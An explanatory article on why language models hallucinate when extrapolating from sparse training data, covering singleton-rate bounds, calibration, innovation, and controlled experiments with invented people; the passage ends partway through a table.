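# Extrapolation from sparse data and false statements in language models

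## What it means for a language model to fill a gap

A large language model is a program that generates text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. No training text covers everything, and when a question falls outside it, a model will often infer an answer from patterns in what the text did cover. Inferring an unseen fact from patterns in related cases is called *extrapolation*. The result may be correct, or it may be a *hallucination*, a plausible statement that is false. In tests where researchers give the model documents to work from, they also call a statement a hallucination if the documents do not support it.

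*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) treats correct and false outputs as part of the same old machine learning problem, generalization. No training set lists every sum of two integers, so a model that can add must extrapolate. Xu pictures the model as a curve that passes through the training examples and continues across the empty space between them. An output in that space may be correct or wrong, and nothing available during training can show which.

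### How training produces a distribution over answers

In *pretraining*, the first of two main stages of training, developers fit the model to a very large collection of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage x from the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, meaning that the model comes to approximate the distribution that the text came from.

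Suppose a certain kind of sentence has one common ending 90 times in 100 and another ending the other 10 times. If the model gives the common ending a probability of q, its average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues derive a weak form of calibration from the pretraining objective. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated.

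The probabilities a language model gives to all possible replies must add up to one for every question, so the model always assigns probability to some replies, even if the training text contained nothing about the question. "I don't know" is one of these replies and shares the total with every specific answer. Its share after pretraining depends on how often similar replies follow similar questions in the training text.

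*Post-training* then shifts probability from some responses to others. Developers do this by showing the model examples of good replies or rewarding the replies they prefer. This stage can teach a model to decline a question, but it can also disturb calibration, as it did in GPT-4, because the model is no longer trained only to match the frequencies of text. Neither stage gives the model a list of the facts it has stored. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from its trained weights, without documents or search. The same computation produces both recalled and extrapolated answers.

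### One surname, two questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Mila Dimitrova, an invented person whom no document in the training data mentions. Her surname is common in Bulgaria. Suppose also that 90 of every 100 people with this surname in the training text come from Bulgaria, and that the other ten come from ten different countries. (These figures are made up for the illustration.)

The user asks for her country of birth. A model that has matched the frequencies gives Bulgaria a probability of 0.9. If it outputs the most probable answer, and if the people users ask about resemble the people in the text, it will be right for about 900 of every 1,000 such people. But chatbots often choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of a correct answer is then the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.9² + 10 × 0.01², or about 81%, so the estimate is still useful.

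Now the user asks for her birthday. Her surname doesn't help predict the date, so each of the 365 dates gets a probability of about 0.27%. Picking the most probable date or drawing one at random would each give the right answer for about three in 1,000 people. A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, meaning it can't be predicted from patterns in other data. Kalai and colleagues formally analyze errors on such facts.

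The model answered both questions the same way, by taking the name, computing a distribution and producing an answer from it. It may be perfectly calibrated in both cases, since 0.27% is an accurate estimate for any given date. The problem is that the reply gives a date without its 0.27% probability.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

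The model answers the country question with "Bulgaria" at a probability of 0.9 for all 1,000 Dimitrovas, and for about 100 of them the answer is wrong. Low confidence could in principle warn a user about the birthday, but it can't warn them about the country of a Dimitrova born in Canada, because the model's confidence in "Bulgaria" is high for her too. The link between surname and birthplace is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link in the data that does not determine the individual case. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of link by varying its strength in artificial training data.

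Experimental evidence supports the idea that useful and useless inferences have a common origin. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on facts about fictitious people. After training on a few people who lived in Paris and spoke French, the models extended the link to others for whom the training data gave only the city. They also extended meaningless links, such as one between a person's city and the programming language they use, though generally less strongly.

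### Voters who do not exist

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested this kind of inference on real names. The study gave models the full name and county of voters in Florida and North Carolina and asked them to label each voter as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. It then compared the labels with the race that voters had reported at registration. Each state's sample had 2,500 voters from each of the four named groups, so a model that gave everyone the same label would score at most 25%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 83.8% in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina.

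These scores might reflect memory of the voter files rather than inference. To test this, Dasanaike joined the first and middle names of one voter to the surname of another in the same racial group, and kept only full names that appear in none of the voter files. On balanced samples of 2,000 in each state, Gemini 3.0 Flash did at least as well on the recombined names as on the real ones.

| State | Real names | Recombined names |
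|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Florida | 83.2% | 84.2% |

A recombined name belongs to no voter in the files, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the group from which both halves came. The model cannot have recalled the individual from the files and had to rely on associations between parts of names and groups. Dasanaike cautions that the recombined names may still occur in the training data through other sources. However, another check also suggests that the model does not depend on recalling individuals. Gemini correctly classified 81.8% of North Carolina voters who first registered in 2025, after its training data was collected, and 84.5% of those who had registered by 2010. With 400 people in each sample, that difference is within sampling error.

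The same study also contains cases that fall between the country question and the birthday question. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Gemini correctly identified the sect of 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. Dasanaike found that models tend to over-predict the largest group where naming patterns overlap. When a model has no usable pattern, it still gives an answer, and its output shifts toward whatever is most common overall.

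### Four responses to a gap

A model that lacks a record of Dimitrova can respond in four ways:

- It can state a guess as fact: "She comes from Bulgaria."
- It can mark the guess as one: "The surname suggests Bulgaria, but I have no information about her."
- It can decline to answer, or reply that the answer is unknown or impossible to determine. This is *abstention*.
- It can fetch a document, such as a published biography, and base its answer on that. This is *retrieval grounding*.

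A guess is *speculation*, a claim that goes beyond the available evidence, whether or not the model marks it as a guess. Readers cannot tell an unmarked guess from a recalled fact, but a phrase such as "the surname suggests" lets them judge how much to rely on the answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The best response to a gap therefore depends on how likely the guess is to be right. A hedged guess of "Bulgaria" will usually be right and so rank above no answer, but a hedged guess at a birthday will be wrong, and rank below no answer, 364 times in 365. The ranking does not specify how much better one outcome is than the next, so it does not determine how probable an answer must be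 before a model should offer it.

OpenAI's Model Spec has an example similar to the birthday. MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters with no visible relation to the original. The MD5 code for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may recall it, and OpenAI wants the model to give it. OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty about the code for "gremlin" and recommend a tool that computes it. A wrong code counts as a violation even if the model says "I believe" before it, and as a worse violation if the model states it without a hedge. The remedy for the birthday is different because a tool can calculate an MD5 code from the word alone, but Dimitrova's birthday can be found only if someone has recorded it.

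*Over-abstention* is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. Xu's example is a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" but answers "I don't know" when asked for 1\*2. A model that declined everything it had not memorized would make no false inferences, but it would be about as useful as a database search. In the Dimitrova case, a rule that required a record of the person would block every guessed birthday, but it would also block about 900 correct guesses of country per 1,000 people.

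### Gaps in the training data and gaps in the prompt

The prompt is the text a model receives with a request, including any documents that a user pastes in or a search system adds. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a gap as a case where the necessary information is missing from the prompt, the retrieved documents and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. On this account, the error happens at output, when the system presents a completion based only on prior patterns as if evidence supported it.

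The absences can come apart. Suppose the user pastes in a staff page that lists Dimitrova's job, office and date of birth. The training data still contain nothing about her, but the page is *sufficient context* for the birthday question, meaning supplied text that contains enough information to answer it. The model has only to read the date correctly. (The page itself may be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

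Now suppose the page is about Albert Einstein's physics and leaves out his birthday. The prompt has a gap, but the model's weights probably contain the date, since training text repeats it many times and, as Kalai and colleagues note, large models seldom err on facts that common. A model that answers from memory will probably be right. Whether it should answer depends on the task. A user with a general question wants the date, while a user who asked what the page contains wants to know that it isn't there.

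An incomplete document can make a guess more plausible without supporting it as an answer. For example, a staff page that places Dimitrova in the Sofia office makes it more probable that she was born in Bulgaria, but it is not sufficient context for the question because it does not establish where she was born.

### False claims and unsupported claims

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that "hallucination" at first meant output without grounding in the input, then widened to include output that is wrong about the world as models grew more capable. The two senses overlap, but an unsupported claim can be true. If Dimitrova does come from Bulgaria, the guess was correct even though no document supported it.

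*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for judging a model's answer against a short reference answer. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under *factual correctness*, an answer is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue. Suppose the reference is "Bulgaria" and the model answers "Bulgaria, in the city of Plovdiv". Both criteria count this as a hallucination if Plovdiv is wrong, but only reference faithfulness does if Plovdiv is right.

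The choice has large effects on measured error rates. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, a human annotator checked 900 answers from three small models and labeled 499 factually correct. Other models then judged the same answers. When the instructions stressed support in the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 381 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. When the instructions stressed factual correctness, it marked only 76, but the number of incorrect answers it accepted rose from 4 to 47 out of 401. The change in instructions had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which wrongly marked 84 correct answers under the first version and 54 under the second.

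Valjakka and colleagues do not treat faithfulness as a mistaken standard. A summary of a contract should contain only what the contract supports, so a true addition from elsewhere is still a fault. But a count of hallucinations means little unless the reader knows which standard was used. The sentence "She comes from Bulgaria" can earn a point in a quiz without documents but count as a hallucination in a test that requires answers to come from a staff page.

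## Theory: how often a model must err on rare facts

The number of things that a collection of text mentions only once can be used to estimate how much the collection leaves out. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used it to prove a minimum rate of false statements for one class of language models. Later papers have generalized the proof and questioned its assumptions.

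### Estimating what a sample left out

Suppose that ten documents each give one person's birthday. Four are about Ana, three are about Boris, and Chen, Dara and Emil have one each. The Good-Turing method uses the share of documents whose subject appears exactly once to estimate the chance that the next document from the same source will be about somebody new. Here the estimate is three in ten.

This works because any of the ten documents could equally well have come last. If the last one was about Chen, Dara or Emil, that person would have been new to someone who had read only the other nine, since each of the three appears in just one document. Ana and Boris each appear in more than one, so they would not have been new. The chance that the last document was about a new person is therefore three in ten.

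The estimate is of the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item is something the sample doesn't contain. The missing mass is a share of future documents and doesn't directly measure how many people the sample missed. Three of the five people in the example appear once, but the estimate is 30%, not 60%, because it divides by the number of documents. For a language model's training data, the estimate is called the *singleton rate*.

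The estimate is poor for small samples and very good for large ones. Kalai and colleagues use a bound in their proofs that places the estimate within about 5.9/√N of the missing mass with 99% probability, where N is the number of documents. This bound is useless for ten documents, but for a million it is about 0.6 percentage points. It holds however common or rare the individual items are, as long as the documents are independent samples from one source.

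Even a collection as large as the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data, and that in collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as the collection grows. Their examples of facts likely to appear only once include unremarkable details in the notes of public meetings.

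### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala consider statements of arbitrary fact, such as a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. They make the setting as favorable to the model as they can:

- Each document contains at most one such statement, and the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
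- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to produce each of them equally often.

The model writes without a prompt. A hallucination here is a false statement in the model's output, where a statement is true if the source can produce it. Calibration concerns whole statements. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with probability z, those statements have an average probability of z in the source.

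With n training documents, the following bound holds with at least 99% probability for any training method:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny if n is large and false statements are numerous enough, which leaves the singleton rate minus the calibration error. This bound holds because a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in the source (the missing mass). Nearly all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the training data separates them from the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements. If half of all lunch posts occur only once in the training data, about half of the lunch posts that a calibrated model writes will be false.

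This behavior is useful in a model that only predicts. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", even though it has no information about what the user ate. But when a program uses the same probabilities to write its own posts, it makes false statements about what people ate.

Kalai and Vempala also show that no one could prove a much higher floor from these assumptions. They construct a model that memorizes every statement in the training data, gives all unseen statements together a probability equal to the singleton rate, and spreads that probability evenly. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. (It would be a terrible language model in other respects.)

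The bound applies to each type of fact separately, so one model can have a high minimum error rate for lunch posts and a low one for book titles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references to books and articles appear many times and should have a low singleton rate. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. These additional errors are consistent with the bound because it is only a minimum.

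### Generating text and judging it

The 2024 proof covers only arbitrary facts and models without prompts. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive the result from a more general one by comparing two tasks: generating a valid text and deciding whether a given text is valid. They call the second task, a yes-or-no problem, Is-It-Valid. Any language model can do it, because the probability the model gives to a text can serve as a score. If a calibrated model's scores separate valid texts from false ones badly, the model must also generate errors.

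Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half of the items in the Is-It-Valid test come from the source of the training data, which contains only valid texts. The other half are random picks from E. The model, acting as a judge, accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

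err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- **err** is the probability that the model generates a text with an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model misjudges. Guessing at random would misjudge half of them.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones.
- **δ** is a calibration error. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of source text that does.

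The factor of two arises in both ways of misjudging a text. If the model accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The model can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 20% of the source, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, and the rest of the 20% consists of false texts.

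The bound is nearly exact for the birthday of Mila Dimitrova, the invented person whom no training document mentions. If "I don't know" is excluded, there are one valid date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

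The reduction also covers errors on things that are not rare, where more data about rare facts would not help. Older *trigram* models predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", because both end in the same two words. It must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind", and Kalai and colleagues show that it errs at least half the time on this pair. Newer models can make errors of this kind when counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

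### Why training makes the calibration error small

The bound would mean little if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining keeps it small. Let A be the set of texts above the threshold, p(A) its share of the source and p̂(A) its share of the model's output. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. This changes the average training loss by

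−p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If texts in A make up 80% of the source but only 70% of the model's output, the slope is −0.1, and raising s slightly lowers the loss. So a model with δ above zero has not reached a minimum of the loss if it is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and training tends to remove the difference between p̂(A) and p(A).

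This is a weak kind of calibration. A weather forecaster meets a similar condition if, over all the days with a forecast above some level, it rains as often on average as forecast, even if the individual forecasts are poor. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability also has δ = 0, so the argument doesn't require the model to be good. Someone with access to the training data and the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it.

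### The bound for birthdays

Kalai and colleagues then apply the reduction to arbitrary facts. Each prompt c, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a single correct answer, which nature picks at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other prompts. The source sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know", which also counts as valid. E_c is the set of wrong answers to c, N is the number of training examples, and sr is the singleton rate, here the number of prompts that have exactly one answered example divided by N. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model with

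err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The min selects the smallest set of wrong answers. The 2 is the number of valid replies, which are the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

The proof's central step is that training can't depend on answers missing from the training data. One can therefore treat the birthdays of unseen people as if they were drawn after training. Whatever the model's probabilities are, it will misjudge half of the test items about these people on average. Doubling the resulting error rate gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

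There is also a ceiling, in the sense that some calibrated model does no worse than

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

This model memorizes every answer in the training data. For a person not in that data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does for that person, and otherwise picks a date at random.

Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons (sr = 0.20) and the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0). A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term of the floor is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. With a million training examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8 points. The floor is then 20 − 0.55 − 11.8, or about 7.7%. The table repeats the calculation for larger training sets.

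| Birthday examples in training | Floor for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the floor is negative and therefore rules out no error rate. The singleton rate is the same in every row, and the floor is lower for small collections only because the proof allows more for chance, so a lower floor doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer mistakes. As N grows, the floor and ceiling both approach the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore summarize the theorem by saying that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once.

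The memorizing model answers correctly about everyone who appears once in the training data and errs only on people who are absent from it. The singletons can be used only to estimate how often users will ask about absent people, assuming users ask about people in the same proportions as the source. A real model may also fail to memorize something it saw once, but that error would be in addition to the ones the theorem counts.

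Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data is not enough to remove these errors. If obituaries and biographies nearly always state a date, a calibrated model will nearly always state one too, whether or not the person appeared in training.

The theorem is weak when there are few possible answers. If a question has only ten plausible wrong answers, the second term alone is 2/10, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The theorem is also uninformative for widely repeated facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Most capitals appear so often that the singleton rate is about zero.

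### Innovation

All these floors fall as calibration error rises, which suggests that a badly calibrated model might avoid hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026) examine this possibility in *Innovation*, using the framework of Kalai and Vempala. They define *innovation* as giving a probability above zero to statements outside the training data. The innovation rate is the total probability of these statements. Unlike calibration, it depends only on the model and the training data.

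Every model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training data contain only true statements. The converse holds with high probability. Let K be the largest number of statements that could be true and |U| the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

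They also bound the rate. Suppose K/|U| is one in a million and a model assigns 5% of its probability to unseen statements. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of that 5% goes to false statements. This calculation does not depend on calibration. A model can avoid the error by giving up innovation, but not by giving up calibration alone.

A second bound has an intuitive proof. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones because so few are true. If it concentrates the probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false because the model has no basis for choosing it. Either way, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. This bound is very low when K is large, but it holds at a confidence level where the earlier bounds are vacuous.

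Das and Srivastava also conclude that more training data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. Their bounds lack a correction found in one of Kalai and Vempala's, which assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, not that the source produces them equally often. That correction grows with the number of documents until the bound excludes nothing. More data can still reduce the number of errors, because a larger collection leaves less out and a calibrated model should then innovate less. But under Das and Srivastava's assumptions, nearly every statement the model generates beyond its training data is still false.

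Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to six words. They trained these models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of generated texts judged not to be possible reviews closely followed the share that did not occur in the training data. The experiment has limited relevance to facts because the judges assessed whether a text resembled a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

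### When a pattern predicts the unseen fact

These proofs rely mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for Dimitrova's country of birth. In the earlier illustration, "She was born in Bulgaria" has a 90% chance of being true and "She was born in Canada" only 1%. No document states either one, so a model that answers "Bulgaria" innovates, but it is usually right.

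Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their facts are ones a model can't infer. They also prove a version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, but the correction for false statements is then r times larger. This version allows for mild patterns. If many people ate the same lunch every day, however, r would be so large that the bound would be useless. Kalai and Vempala expect that models might hallucinate less in that case because they could learn people's habits.

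Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that the assumption rules out discoveries, meaning true statements that are absent from the training data. Under the original assumptions, the expected total probability that a model gives to these statements is close to zero, whatever the training method. The theory therefore also rules out useful extrapolation.

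Their alternative divides unseen statements into two groups. The *frontier* consists of candidates that the training data make plausible but not certain, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The remaining statements are arbitrary, as before. Within the probability that a model gives to the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, the model produces one true frontier statement per false one if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and nine if every candidate is as likely as Dimitrova's birth in Bulgaria.

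The singleton rate still matters in this version, but it now limits true statements as well as false ones. Take a calibrated model, a large collection with a singleton rate of 20%, and a frontier with α = 0.5 and β = 0.9. If the model assigns all of its probability for unseen statements to the frontier, then by the theorems the expected share of new true statements in its output is between 10% and 18%. The expected share of false statements is between 2% and 10%, compared with almost 20% if nothing predicts the unseen facts. If the model assigns most of its probability for unseen statements to arbitrary ones, the lower limit on new true statements falls toward zero and the result approaches Kalai and Vempala's.

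The singleton rate shows how much of a calibrated model's output will be statements absent from its training data, and the patterns in that data determine what fraction of those statements are true. The theorems take α and β as given, so anyone applying them to a real dataset must first find out how well its patterns predict unseen facts.

The other simplifications matter less, though not all of them make the floor conservative. Errors in the training data and multiple ways of stating the same fact would probably raise the rate of hallucination. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other features of real text might lower it, for instance if documents with several facts make models less prone to invent new ones. Their definition of truth is also narrow. Das and Srivastava point out that, under this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever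 it made a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a correct one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their 2024 paper as proof that hallucination is inevitable, although its title says that calibrated models "must" hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues support the warning with the counterexample of a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If its database were correct, it would never state a falsehood.

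Such programs can avoid errors without violating the bound because their δ is large enough to reduce the floor to zero. A model that only recites training documents rejects every unseen true statement, so 2·err_iiv is 20% when the missing mass is 20%. But all of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source, so δ is also 20% and the floor is zero. (This assumes there are more possible false statements than training documents.) A model that always says "I don't know", trained on a source that always gives an answer, has a δ of 1. Both models approximate the source poorly, and pretraining would move a model away from either.

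The theorems apply to base models, and developers can change a model's behavior afterward. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They attribute the errors that persist largely to tests that reward guessing.

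Other researchers have proved or argued that hallucination is inevitable in a stronger sense. Kalai and colleagues cite Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, who in 2024 called it an innate limitation of large language models. Das and Srivastava mention a framework by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which hallucination is inevitable even without calibration. Kalai and colleagues also summarize work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or lack breadth, meaning that it will miss some valid ones.

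The results on breadth are compatible with the counterexample, because a database with a calculator avoids errors by giving up breadth, as does a model that never innovates. The disagreement is largely about which systems the claim that errors are "inevitable" should cover. If the claim covers anything that answers questions, the counterexample refutes it. If it covers only models that extrapolate freely from finite data, some error is very hard to avoid, because a pattern that holds in most cases fails in others.

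Abstaining when uncertain reduces these errors but may not eliminate them. A calibrated model that answers only when its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right will decline to guess any Dimitrova's birthday, but it will still answer "Bulgaria" for every one of them, including those for whom it is wrong. With a 95% threshold, it would not name a country for any of them, which would remove the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

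## Controlled training experiments: where the guesses come from

The assumptions behind these proofs are hard to check on a released model because nobody can list every fact in a web-sized collection of text. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on text about invented people.

### Why researchers invent people

A program gives each person a name and a few attributes from fixed lists, then inserts them into sentence templates. The researchers therefore know every fact the model could have learned. They can set how often each person appears and how strongly one attribute predicts another, and they can ask about people they know are absent from the training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li developed the design that several of these studies adapt.

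If an experiment starts from an existing model, an invented name may already appear in that model's training data. To avoid this, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses only names that do not occur in OpenWebText, a stand-in for GPT-2's training data, and includes biographies for 2,000 of them. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) also uses 2,000 people, but in pairs who share a home, so one person's address can be inferred from the other's.

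### From overall statistics to individuals

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked what a model with 44 million parameters had learned at each stage of its training. The default population has 64,000 people with six attributes each: date of birth, place of birth, university, major, employer and current city. A program draws each attribute independently, so they are all arbitrary facts. Over a default training run, the model trains on about 32 differently worded biographies of each person.

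The researchers measure knowledge by the training loss on the attribute words alone. For example, a model that has learned only the list of 100 possible majors gives each one a probability of 1%, so its average loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Averaging such values over the six attributes gives a *no-knowledge baseline*, the best possible loss for a model with no information about individuals. For each person, the researchers also hold back 5 of the 25 templates per attribute and test the model on those, so it can't score well by repeating a memorized sentence.

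Learning went through three phases. The model very quickly learned the overall statistics, such as which majors exist and how common they are. Its loss then plateaued at the no-knowledge baseline, and it got almost no individual's attributes right. It began to link names to attributes only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, and the same pattern appeared in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters.

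Zucchet and colleagues found that the model was developing a recall mechanism during the plateau. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word contributes to a prediction. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns at various stages of training, then trained a new model from scratch using the saved patterns in place of its own. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. By that stage, the original model was attending more to the person's name when predicting an attribute, whereas earlier it had relied mostly on the words that indicate the type of attribute.

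The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, its predictions for these people matched the overall frequencies, which is the right response when the model has no other information. Soon afterward, as it began to learn about individuals, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline, a sign of overconfidence. For example, a model that gives one of 100 majors a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among the others has an average loss of 5.2 on unseen people, compared with 4.6 for a model that gives every major the same probability.

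Here a hallucination is a confident prediction of a wrong attribute, and it appears together with accurate recall. One likely reason is that the names overlap. The program draws surnames from a list of 1,000, so an average surname belongs to about 64 of the 64,000 people. An unseen person will usually share each part of their name with dozens of known people. Once the model predicts attributes from names, a new combination of familiar parts can also produce a confident prediction. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that unseen names may be hard to distinguish from similar stored ones, and that the problem may grow with the number of people, but they did not test which known people influence a given guess.

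The singleton bound can't explain these errors. Each person in the training data appears there many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is consistent with any error rate. The errors arise because the test questions are about people who never appear in the source of the training data, whereas the theorem assumes that questions come from that source. This departure from the theorem's assumption is realistic, because a chatbot's users can ask about anyone.

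The model still gave its top prediction a lower average probability for unseen people than for known ones, and spread more probability over the alternatives. This difference in confidence should allow a detector to catch some of the errors, at least when the attributes are arbitrary.

Fine-tuning the model on the missing people later did not work well either. Zucchet and colleagues found that its performance on the original individuals collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies only partly prevented this. Fine-tuning on people the model had already read about was safer. In a population of 128,000, where 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else, the model got about half of the non-celebrities' attributes right. Fine-tuning on the non-celebrities raised this to nearly 70% without the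 rapid collapse.

### A surname that predicts a city

The names in that experiment carry no information about an unseen person. Wang and colleagues added such information in controlled amounts. They generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute, such as a birth city. A person got the surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise got one picked at random from all possible values. The surname therefore predicts nothing about the attribute at ρ = 0 and determines it at ρ = 1.

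Suppose there are 200 possible cities and ρ is 0.9. The surname's city can also come up in the random draw, so its total probability is 0.9 + 0.1/200, or 0.9005. Each of the other 199 cities has a probability of 0.0005. A calibrated model that answers questions about 1,000 unseen people will name the surname's city every time with about 90% confidence, and it will be wrong about 100 times.

As in the Dimitrova example, the model's confidence can't show which 100 answers are wrong, because the model has no information about the random draw that decided them. Asking the same question ten times doesn't help, since the model will give the surname's city about nine times for every person. The table shows how the problem changes with ρ and what happens if the model answers only when its confidence is above 80%.

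| ρ | Probability of the surname's city | Wrong guesses per 1,000 people | Wrong guesses left with an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 995 | 0 |
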